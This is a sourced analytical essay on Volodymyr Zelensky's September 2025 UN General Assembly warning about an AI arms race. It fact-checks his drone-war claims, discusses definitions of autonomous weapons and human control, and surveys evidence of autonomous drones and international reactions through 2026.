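# Volodymyr Zelensky's 2025 UN warning about an arms race in AI weapons

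## The speech of 24 September 2025 and its argument

On 24 September 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine told the United Nations General Assembly in New York that the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history" because this one includes artificial intelligence (AI). He asked for global rules on the use of AI in weapons and called them as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He was speaking in the general debate, the Assembly's yearly meeting at which national leaders give speeches. Most of his speech concerned Russia's war against Ukraine, and only a few sentences near the middle dealt with AI.

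Zelensky's office published the official English text, *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (2025), the same day. Press reports differ from it in places. For instance, the official text gives the number of countries in Ukraine's supporting coalition as "more than 30", while UN News' *We have no choice but to fight, Ukraine’s Zelenskyy tells world leaders* gives it as more than 40.

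### The setting

Russia's full-scale invasion, which began in February 2022, was in its fourth year when Zelensky spoke, and that September the war seemed to be spilling into NATO countries. Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of 9–10 September. Poland's deputy prime minister, Radosław Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, counted 19 breaches and said that Polish and NATO air forces judged them deliberate. In remarks that NATO (2025) released the same day, Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, did not call the breaches deliberate. He said that the assessment was still going on, but that the incident was "absolutely reckless" whether or not Russia had intended it.

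On 19 September three armed Russian fighter jets spent more than ten minutes in Estonian airspace, according to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body. The Kremlin said the planes had stayed in international airspace, according to CBS News' *Copenhagen Airport shut down for hours by large, unidentified drones flying nearby* (2025). Drones appeared over Copenhagen on 22 September, and others disrupted Oslo's airport the same evening. TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025) reports that Danish police thought "a capable operator" had flown the Copenhagen drones but had identified no suspects.

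On 23 September, the day before the speech, Donald Trump met Zelensky at the UN and then wrote on social media that Ukraine could win back all the land it had lost. NPR's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race* (2025) explained that his administration had previously held that Kyiv would have to give up some territory to end the war. Trump's language had changed, but *Zelenskyy tells UN*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, reported no sign that he had increased actual support.

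Zelensky mentioned the Polish drones, the Estonian jets, the closed airports and the meeting with Trump in his speech. He started from nearly the opposite view to that of several other leaders, who defended the UN's founding idea the same day. King Felipe VI of Spain, for example, called a rules-based world "the best defence against the law of the strongest", according to the United Nations' *Rules-Based Order ‘Best Defence’ against Law of Strongest, Leaders Stress*.

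### Autonomous weapons and human control

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

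Under this definition, a weapon can be autonomous without AI; a landmine is a crude example. A drone that uses AI to find its own way, or to lock on to a target a person has already chosen, does not count as autonomous on those grounds alone. The definition therefore excludes terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone to such a target in the last part of its flight.

Governments use nearly the same test. They discuss the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Their expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person only sets the parameters of the target. At the group's last session, in September 2026, the chair made the distinction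 more precise, according to a United Nations transcript. People planning an attack who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, but if they name only a class of object and the system decides which members of it to strike, the system is autonomous. The classification depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

Human control is the requirement that a person decides on an attack or can stop it, but states define it differently. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that humans "must always remain in control", while Russia's said that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. Turkey insisted that human control does not mean constant, direct control of a weapon throughout its use. The 2025 draft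 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists ways to achieve this, including limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a means of switching the weapon off in time. A commander could meet these conditions without approving each strike.

Zelensky used neither term. He asked for rules on "how AI can be used in weapons", which is a different category from autonomous weapons. His category includes navigation and terminal guidance, and arguably the software that suggests targets to officers, but not landmines, which don't use AI.

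### From weak institutions to an arms race

Zelensky began his argument with institutions, saying that even during bloodshed "there isn't a single international institution that can truly stop it". People living through war in Sudan, Somalia or Palestine had received decades of "just statements and statements". Russia refused a ceasefire and went on shelling near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, a year after he had warned the same Assembly of a radiation disaster there. Belonging to an alliance did not guarantee protection either. He said 19 Russian drones had entered Poland and the defenders had shot down only four. (Sikorski had counted 19 breaches, which need not mean 19 drones.) Zelensky concluded that "weapons decide who survives", a claim he made twice.

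Zelensky compared drones with rifles and knives, recalling the attempt on Trump's life and the killings in the United States of the activist Charlie Kirk and the Ukrainian refugee Iryna Zarutska. He said a drone attack is harder to stop than any of these, and that tens of thousands of people now know how to kill with drones professionally. Drones were once so expensive and complex that only the strongest countries could use them, he said, but now even simple ones could fly thousands of kilometres. North Korea had announced the test of a strike drone the week before, which he took as proof that countries with limited resources can build weapons dangerous to their neighbours. He asked what would happen when every type of drone became available to "small terrorist groups or cartels".

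Zelensky brought up AI only at this point, as the next stage of the same trend. He said companies were already working on interceptor drones, built to bring down other drones. It was "only a matter of time", and not much time, before drones would fight each other, attack infrastructure and target people "all by themselves", with no human involved "except the few who control AI systems". He did not explain why removing the operator would make things worse, but his earlier figure suggests one reason. Attacks by piloted drones are limited by the number of trained pilots, and autonomy would remove that limit. His remark about "the few" suggests a different worry, that a small number of people would hold too much power, but he did not develop it.

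Then comes the demand for rules, with a deadline attached: "A few years from now might already be too late."

The last step of Zelensky's argument is about money. Ukraine, he said, was already building schools and hospitals underground, and had to spend more on protecting power stations than on building sports or cultural facilities. Farmers were learning to shield their machinery from FPV drones, which are small, cheap drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, often into a target. He argued that other countries would face similar costs later, and that stopping Russia now would be cheaper than guarding every port and ship against terrorists with sea drones, or than waiting to see who first put a nuclear warhead on a simple drone.

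Zelensky said that stopping the war would also stop "the global arms race". This is the most important step in his argument and the least supported, since it is true only if the war is what drives the race. War does give both sides a reason to improve their weapons every month and a place to test them, and he observed that with each year of fighting "weapons become even more deadly". But several of the developments he cited would outlast a ceasefire. The tens of thousands of drone operators would keep their skills, North Korea would keep its drone, and the companies developing interceptors would still have customers. His evidence supports only the weaker claim that ending the war would probably slow the race.

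### What existed and what he predicted

Zelensky mixed descriptions of existing drone warfare with forecasts. By his account, in September 2025 Ukraine already had drones with a range of 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres, and cheap drones had created "dead zones" dozens of kilometres across in which nothing could move. He also said that sea drones had pushed the Russian navy into remote bays of the Black Sea, and that cheap drones had destroyed or damaged dozens of Russian strategic bombers in the operation called "Spiderweb". His forecasts included fully autonomous drones that hunt people, nuclear-armed drones, and a cartel with every type of drone.

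He marked the boundary himself. The drones behind the dead zones, he said, were "mass-produced, simple drones, and without AI – yet".

That qualifier seems to conflict with his main claim. Zelensky said, in the present tense, that the arms race is the most destructive in history because it includes AI, but a minute or so later he said that the drones doing such damage had no AI. Both statements can be true if he meant a race to develop weapons, with the worst of the destruction still to come. In that case, "most destructive" is also a prediction rather than a description of the weapons of 2025.

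### What the demand left out

Zelensky's demand is two sentences long. He offered no treaty text and named no forum in which states should write one. He did not define the weapons or uses of AI that the rules should forbid, and he proposed no means of enforcement.

Zelensky was more specific elsewhere in the speech, where he asked the European Union to help Moldova "with funding and energy support". He closed with three numbered points, on Ukraine's new security coalition, its arms exports and what other countries should do about the war. He did not include rules on AI in any of them. His office's summary (President of Ukraine, 2025) puts pressure on Russia in the headline and the call for AI rules in the middle. United Nations press staff left the call out of their summary. The call looks more like a supporting argument for stopping Russia than a proposal he expected delegates to work on.

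A speech to the General Assembly is a poor place to draft a treaty, but Zelensky could have borrowed more precise demands. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, had called for specific bans and restrictions by 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). In October 2025, a month after Zelensky spoke, the ICRC set out what these should be. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the kinds of target and on the length, scale and area of an operation, no use where civilians are present, and a human supervisor able to step in.

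By August 2026 the Red Cross had also specified a forum and a date for negotiations. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged the parties to the CCW to negotiate a legally binding treaty or protocol in 2027. Zelensky's request is much harder for a government to refuse than this one because it is so general. A state that favours a total ban and a state that favours a voluntary code could both say that they agreed with him.

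### Asking for law, selling weapons

Zelensky spent the first part of his speech on the failure of international law, then called for international rules on AI in weapons. But if weapons rather than law decide who survives, such rules seem pointless, because a government that ignores the UN Charter is unlikely to follow them.

The best reply is one Zelensky had given the Security Council the day before, when he said, "Behind every international institution, there must be real strength to enforce decisions" (President of Ukraine, *Address by the President at the High-Level Meeting*, 2025). On this view, law without force is incomplete but still useful. He made the same point more mildly in the General Assembly speech, saying that law "doesn't work fully" without powerful friends. Read this way, his appeals for rules and for weapons don't contradict each other.

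Zelensky's proposal, as it stood, did not meet his own standard for effective law. He told the Security Council that the Budapest Memorandum, under which Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for promises about its security, had shown that such promises "can turn into blabbering". A treaty on AI weapons with nobody to enforce it would be another promise of that kind. He wanted the Council's permanent members to act when law alone cannot, but Russia is one of them, and he complained in the same address that it uses its veto with impunity.

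The standard may be too strict. The ICRC counts the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding laser weapons among the most effective measures of their kind, because states agreed to them before the weapons had spread. Neither had the kind of enforcer Zelensky had in mind. Drones are a harder case because, by his own account, they had already spread and Ukraine's defence depended on them.

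Zelensky's announcement about exports is harder to reconcile with his warning. After describing how fast weapons spread, he said that Ukraine had decided to "open up arms exports" and told other countries, "You don't need to start this race from scratch".

There is a good case in Zelensky's defence. He distinguished the state that had started the war from the states arming themselves against it, and said that Ukraine had no choice but to build its drones. A country under attack that gave up weapons unilaterally, hoping for common rules later, might not survive until those rules were agreed. The exports were to go to allies, and Kyiv was easing its old restrictions only where its own stocks were covered, according to KSL. Some of what he asked for that week was also plainly defensive. He had proposed to the Security Council a joint system for shooting down Russian missiles and drones, arguing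 that Russia could not keep fighting on the ground once it had lost the war in the sky. More interceptors in more countries would make the kind of attacks he feared less likely to succeed.

But he offered more than interceptors. He spoke of "powerful systems – tested in a real war", in a speech that had just praised long-range drones and the strike on Russia's bombers. Ukraine had kept its restrictions to stop its technology from reaching its enemies. If the danger is that drones pass from strong states to weaker ones and then to terrorists, every new buyer, however friendly, adds a little to it. The defence explains why Ukraine arms itself and its allies, but it does not address where the weapons go next. In his speech, Zelensky attached no condition to the offer, either about resale or about keeping a person in control of attacks, though he could have done so without waiting for a treaty.

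## Drones and AI in the war: checking the speech's claims

Each use of AI in drones takes over part of a pilot's job, so an attack without AI is a useful starting point.

### How a piloted strike works

One crew watches the ground from a reconnaissance drone and reports a vehicle or a group of soldiers. A second crew, some kilometres behind the front, sends an FPV drone with an explosive charge towards the spot. The pilot finds the target through the drone's camera, decides whether to hit it and steers the drone into it. One radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another carries the video back.

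A jammer breaks a link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. It can drown out a stronger transmitter that is farther from the receiver. An attacking drone flies away from its pilot and often towards a jammer. As it drops low, hills and trees block the pilot's signal. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most.

One remedy for radio jamming is a fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels as it flies, which carries the commands and video. This requires no AI and is immune to radio noise, but the cable adds weight and can snag. The other remedy is software that can continue the mission without the pilot.

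### What software does and what people still decide

Jammers block satellite navigation too, so some drones navigate by matching the camera's view against stored images of the terrain. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews, reports that Ukraine uses this method for short flights and strikes deep inside Russia. A person still chooses the destination and the target.

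Autonomous navigation seems to make drone attacks much more likely to succeed. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study published before the speech by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that it raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. These figures warrant some caution because the study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell.

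Recognition software marks objects in a drone's video that resemble targets such as tanks. CSIS put its average range in combat at about one kilometre, up from 300 metres. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, told Euromaidan Press that its model identified Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty, but an officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests AI regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The officer's account is the better evidence, because a model's certainty score does not measure how often it is right. In ordinary use, the pilot still chooses which of the marked objects to attack.

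Terminal guidance starts after the pilot has decided to attack a target. The pilot locks the software on to the target, and the software steers the drone there even if the link drops. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack. According to one developer, the lock quickly becomes unreliable when the target fills only a few pixels, so a cheap camera limits the range.

Interceptor drones use a similar target lock to chase other drones. People generally launch them and choose their targets. Mistakes matter less because the targets usually carry no crew, so armies may well let weapons choose targets without a person in air defence before they allow it elsewhere.

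Software has made the least progress in coordinating groups of drones. CSIS found only small experiments on the Ukrainian side. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found no public evidence of combat use for a swarm system that the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt had promoted since 2021.

Even partial automation reduces the need for skilled pilots. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. This software could let many more people kill with drones than the tens of thousands of professionals Zelensky worried about.

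Ukraine also uses AI behind the front to help plan combat operations, as Hunder reported in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A pilot who attacks whatever such software proposes is formally in control but may be deciding very little.

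### How many drones, and how many with AI

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS. That year its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, or about one for every 200 built. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites President Vladimir Putin's statement in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year.

There is no comparable count of Russian drones with AI, only a series of sightings. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, the first confirmed use of a Shahed long-range attack drone with a camera and an AI module was in June 2025. That month, Stepanenko (2025), an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, published the report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Zelensky's remark in September that the drones behind the "dead zones" were "without AI – yet" therefore fits what others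 knew at the time.

AI guidance then spread. By January 2026 both armies had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), Newser's summary of a New York Times report. But in May 2026 Kramer, the Times's Kyiv bureau chief, wrote in *Enter the killer robots* that AI in Ukraine's weapons was still "in its infancy".

The best-known casualty figure comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in mid-2026. He said in an interview for Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026) that drones caused about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* repeats the number from that interview, so it is not independent confirmation. Fedorov had raised the share of weapons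 spending that went to drones and other new technology from 60% to 90%, which gave him a reason to choose a high estimate. The figure covers only Russian losses and includes all kinds of drones, most of them piloted.

Piloted drones kill civilians too. In June 2025, Lennon reported in *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate 'killer robots'* that Russian drones had killed more than 150 civilians in the Kherson region over several months. UN-appointed investigators called the attacks crimes against humanity. The attackers targeted these people deliberately, so human control of the drones did not protect them.

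### The factual claims

**Poland.** Zelensky said that 19 drones entered Poland and that four were shot down. Poland counted 19 breaches of its airspace rather than 19 drones. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament on 10 September that the defenders had shot down three drones and probably a fourth. Neither difference affects Zelensky's point that most of the drones got through.

**Dead zones.** Zelensky said that cheap drones had created areas "dozens of kilometers" across where nothing moves. Other sources support that distance. Ragnar Sass wrote in an Arab News opinion piece, *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, that fibre-optic drones could strike up to 30 kilometres from the front. By July 2026 the zone was wider than the range of standard artillery shells, about 29 kilometres, according to Kramer. "Nothing moves" is an exaggeration. Movement in the zone had become very dangerous,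 but Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, and infantry still mounted assaults.

Zelensky said Ukraine's drones had a range of 2,000–3,000 kilometres. Less than two weeks after the speech, officials in the Russian city of Tyumen reported drones at an oil refinery there, roughly 2,000 kilometres from Ukraine, which supports the lower figure. When he spoke, the only support for the upper figure was Ukraine's own claim.

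Russia did move most of its Black Sea Fleet's major warships from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, east to Novorossiysk. Zelensky gave sea drones all the credit, but missiles deserve a good part of it. Ukrainian missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the Moskva, in April 2022 and hit the fleet's headquarters in September 2023. The sea drones also didn't use AI to choose targets. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that human pilots controlled even the Magura V7, which shot down two Russian warplanes in May 2025.

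In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. The SBU said it hit 41 aircraft, but two US officials told Reuters that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Zelensky said that "dozens" of strategic bombers were "destroyed or damaged". This is possible only if Ukraine's count is right, and that count included some planes that were not bombers. Even the US figure would be a heavy loss, because Russia no longer builds most of these types of aircraft.

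AI played a supporting role in the operation. According to the SBU, people flew the drones remotely, and software took over along a planned route when the signal failed. People had chosen the target aircraft beforehand. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that after the attack, Russian crews put tyres and different coats of paint on their planes to make them harder for drones with machine vision to recognise.

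North Korean state media did announce a test of tactical attack drones the week before the speech, and reported that Kim Jong Un had called for faster work on AI. The announcement does not show how well the drones performed. North Korea is also a weak example of the danger from countries with limited resources, since it could already threaten its neighbours with nuclear weapons.

Zelensky mostly got the facts of the drone war right but slightly overstated them. The exception was Spiderweb, for which he relied on the high count. Little of what he described depended on AI.

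### The most destructive arms race?

"Most destructive" could refer to damage already done. Fedorov told Kramer in spring 2026 that Russia was losing about 35,000 soldiers a month, killed and wounded. If that and his later figure of 95% for the share of casualties caused by drones are both right, drones killed or wounded about 33,000 a month. Over six months, that would be about 200,000, close to the upper estimate for deaths from the two atomic bombs of 1945, though the drone figure includes the wounded.

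That does not make this arms race the most destructive in history, because the guns, aircraft and bombs that states built up before and during the two world wars killed tens of millions of people. Fedorov's figures also cannot support Zelensky's reason, that this race is the worst because it includes AI, since most of the drones in those figures had a pilot and little or no AI.

His claim looks weaker if he meant potential damage. If each of the 2 million drones Ukraine built in 2024 had carried two kilograms of explosive, together they would have carried 4,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter of the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Drones do far more harm per kilogram than that suggests, because each can follow a particular person or vehicle. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had about 12,200 nuclear warheads in January 2025, many of them much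 more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. A large nuclear war could kill more people in a day than drones have killed in the whole war in Ukraine. Autonomy would let an army launch more drones at once, but their potential damage would still be far below that of nuclear weapons.

Zelensky may have meant today's arms race as a whole, including both nuclear weapons and AI. That reading is more generous, but the nuclear part of the race was much larger in the mid-1980s, when the world had around 70,000 warheads.

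His claim is stronger as a statement about how likely states are to use the weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while drones kill people every day, and far more governments and armed groups can get drones than nuclear weapons. If nuclear deterrence holds, weapons with AI could do more harm than nuclear weapons ever do. That fear is reasonable, but it is a forecast, and he presented it as a current fact.

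Fedorov made a different comparison in May 2026, calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", meaning that countries that had them would be safe. But a nuclear arsenal deters because everyone knows what it can do and few states have one, and neither is true of cheap drones.

### Had fully autonomous drones arrived by late 2026?

Loose language makes it hard to check Zelensky's forecast that drones would soon fight each other, attack infrastructure and target people by themselves. Sass described a Ukrainian operation of July 2025 as "fully autonomous" because no soldiers took part directly, although it used FPV drones. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war. Experts told The Moscow Times that his statement was mainly a PR move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones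 and Robots*, 2026). Even when no soldiers are on the spot, people can still be steering every machine.

The earliest reported case of a drone killing people on its own predates the speech. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. If so, part of Zelensky's forecast had already come true, in what appears to have been a one-off test by his own side. But the claim comes from a drone manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the story as unconfirmed two months after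 it came out.

There is better evidence for the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded" it as a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software, but no equipment that would have let an operator control the drones. In combat, the drones seemed to select targets independently and to use visual markings to stay together. The lack of control equipment is strong evidence that nobody was steering them, but weaker evidence about who chose the target, since someone could have programmed that in before launch.

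The most detailed case is an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times's report of what Ukrainian experts and investigators found. About six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals. They had cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was not encrypted, so the experts could examine its code, which they said showed the kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. They believe an operator programs in a place, such as a petrol station, and the software picks an object there on arrival, such as a propane tank.

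The evidence comes from one side in the war, but it is unusually specific, and reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones. Whether this drone was autonomous depends on what counts as the target. A person chose the target if it was the petrol station, but if it was a propane tank, the software chose it, and the weapon was autonomous under the test that the chair of the Geneva talks described in September 2026. Counting the tank as the target seems better to me, since whoever programmed the drone could not know exactly what it would hit. The drone may not have hit what the software chose, because according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, it crashed into a wall and its wreckage killed the three people.

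Fedorov told Kramer in July 2026 that Ukraine was also developing a drone that chose its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, and that it had carried out test strikes in Crimea but was not yet in mass production.

Other informed people thought the decisive step was still to come. In interviews with Euromaidan Press, Stepanenko said she was not really seeing automatic decision-making, and a developer for Ukraine's National Guard said nobody had cleanly solved the problems of reliability and identification. Another developer said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. These accounts are largely compatible, because a few drones can select targets by themselves even if no army has a system it trusts enough to use every day.

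Several forecasts of fully autonomous drones were too early. The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines* reports that Yaroslav Aznyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, thought thousands of fully autonomous systems might appear by 2026. In September 2026, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by such drones had not arrived, though she thought hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, two months later, activists at the Geneva talks said drones able to strike independently had been used in "some select instances", but not widely. Their caution is more convincing because campaigners for a ban have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread.

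Zelensky was therefore right that autonomous attacks on infrastructure were close, and probably right about attacks on people, where the evidence is thinner. Autonomous drones fighting each other were further off, and in July 2026 Fedorov still described them as a later stage. Zelensky's aside that only "the few who control AI systems" would be involved fits the evidence least well. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones are ordinary commercial products, and Bondar found that most of the AI components in Russian drones are too. This supports his warning about terrorists and cartels, that a great many people could build such weapons.

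## Reactions to the speech

### What the press reported

Journalists paid more attention to Zelensky's warning about AI than to the rules he asked for. *Ukraine’s Zelensky says world is in ‘most destructive arms race in history’* (Lederer, 2025), an Associated Press report, opened with the arms race but did not mention AI until about two-thirds of the way down. Anyone who stopped reading before then would have missed why Zelensky considered this arms race the worst in history. The report gave one sentence to his demand for rules and three paragraphs to Trump.

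Reuters mentioned Zelensky's request for rules on AI weapons in its second paragraph. But in the version that KSL carried, only two of the 19 paragraphs mention AI, while seven cover Trump and his officials and five cover Ukraine's plan to export weapons. NPR opened with fully autonomous drones. Its bulletin on the day of the speech left out the request for rules. The final version, *Ukraine’s Zelenskyy issues a stark warning about a global arms race* (Leff, 2025), added it in half a sentence.

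Euronews's *Weapons decide who survives, Zelenskyy tells the UN General Assembly* (Vakulina, 2025) led with his attack on the UN. It quoted the AI passage at length but left out the demand that came straight after it. The Washington Examiner's *World is ‘living through the most destructive arms race’: Zelensky* (2025) opened with AI and drones and quoted the demand in full, but omitted Zelensky's main point, that other countries should force Russia to stop. It also reported him as saying that there were no security guarantees on military uses of AI, when he had said that there were no real security guarantees of any kind "except friends and weapons".

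Euronews and the United Nations news service both slightly misquoted Zelensky. In the President of Ukraine's official text, he says that stopping the war "and with it, the global arms race" is cheaper than building bunkers later. Both outlets printed "within the global arms race", which removes his least supported claim, that ending the war would end the arms race.

In Ukraine, the news agency RBC-Ukraine focused on Russia's guilt. Vialko (2025), in *Zelenskyy accuses Russia of arms race*, began by reporting that Ukraine was not engaged in an arms race, since it had only drones for its defence. Zelensky did blame Russia alone, but he did not say that Ukraine was outside the race. He implied that it was already taking part when he offered other countries Ukrainian weapons so that they need not start "this race from scratch".

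Sexton (2025) reported a more immediate threat the next day in *Ukraine*, an article for the German broadcaster DW. In an interview, Zelensky had warned senior Russian officials to end the war or risk becoming targets.

### Russia, the United States and Europe

AP's photographs show that Russian delegates stayed in the hall while Zelensky spoke. Moscow's public replies that week were about Trump, territory and the drones over Poland.

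On the day of the speech, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov responded to Trump. He said that Trump had heard Zelensky's version of events, that Russia had "no alternative" to fighting on, and that it was a mistake to think Ukraine could recapture land, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Rejects Trump's Claim That Ukraine Can Win the War*. He also blamed the war on the refusal of the United States and the European Union to address Russia's security concerns, according to *Ukraine updates* (Hubenko, 2025). This contradicts Zelensky's claim that only Russia was to blame for the war and for the deadlier weapons it produced. But Peskov's account does not explain why Russia had to invade, since even a state with a real security grievance chooses whether to do so.

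Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov addressed the General Assembly on 27 September and disputed one of the incidents Zelensky had relied on, according to a *FACTBOX* summary by Russia's state news agency, TASS. Lavrov said that the drones found in Poland had a range shorter than the distance from the Russian border, and that Russia did not aim drones or missiles at NATO countries. The range argument works only if Russia launched the drones from its main territory, because Poland also borders Belarus, Russia's ally, and the Russian region of Kaliningrad. Lavrov added that Moscow had offered to discuss the incident with Poland's defence ministry.

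Lavrov also spoke of an arms race, but a nuclear one. He promoted President Putin's offer to keep to the main limits of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for one year after it expired. Unlike Zelensky's demand, the offer was tied to a specific agreement with existing numerical limits, and it covered a fixed period.

At Lavrov's press conference afterwards, reporters spent the first hour asking about subjects such as Iran, Gaza, Indian oil purchases and UN staffing. Rev's *Sergey Lavrov Press Conference*, a transcript with gaps in the opening minutes, mentions AI in that hour only as an area of cooperation with India. In October, Lavrov told the newspaper Kommersant that Zelensky had returned from his trip determined to keep fighting and to seek more long-range weapons, according to TASS's *Zelensky resolves to continue war after UN General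 Assembly — Lavrov*.

No American or European government is known to have replied directly to the AI passage. On the day of the speech, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump was growing "incredibly impatient" with Russia, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Lavrov that the killing had to stop. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, responded to Trump's remarks about Ukraine regaining its land by saying that Europe should give Ukraine more support. These statements suited Zelensky's main purpose.

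Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who met Zelensky that day, disagreed most clearly with his central argument. According to the Brazilian government's account, which Hubenko reported, Lula said that a military response would not end the war and that negotiations should begin with the terms of a ceasefire. Zelensky, who also wanted talks, replied that only strong international pressure on Russia would make them possible. Zelensky's case was stronger on one point, since by his account Russia had already refused a ceasefire. Lula's doubt about a military response is harder to dismiss when applied to the arms race, because more weapons for Ukraine would speed up the race, at least until Russia gave in.

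### The Security Council's debate on AI

On the day of the speech, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI and international security. The statements made there are evidence of what governments thought about Zelensky's subject, but they were not replies to him.

Secretary-General Guterres again called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for a legally binding instrument by 2026, according to *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025). He had been pressing the point for years, and in December 2024 he urged the Council to set up international guardrails for AI, according to *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (UN Geneva, 2024). AP was therefore right that Zelensky "echoed" him, but Guterres wanted to ban a class of weapon by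 2026, whereas Zelensky wanted unspecified rules for every use of AI in weapons.

Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as proof that states can agree on rules for dangerous technologies, while Zelensky cited repeated failures of international institutions. Guterres's argument implies that a treaty on autonomous weapons would take ordinary, if difficult, diplomacy, whereas Zelensky's implies that somebody must first make states obey the rules they already have. The history of arms control gives both arguments some support. The limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for years, but they depended on a rough balance between two powers that could each check on the other, and nothing similar exists for cheap drones.

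Several speakers also linked AI to nuclear weapons. Lee compared the challenge of AI with that of the atomic bomb when the UN was founded, and called for new ways to govern AI. Guterres insisted that humans, not machines, must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that his country's conflict with India in May 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported the claim without testing it. Asif spoke for one side of that conflict, and governments often call a drone autonomous when an operator still picks its target. But he was pointing to the danger that an attack by such a weapon could set off a nuclear crisis, which Zelensky had not mentioned in his speech.

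The United States opposed Guterres's position. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council that his government "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the United States had taken a different tone less than a year earlier, when it hosted the Council's previous debate on AI.

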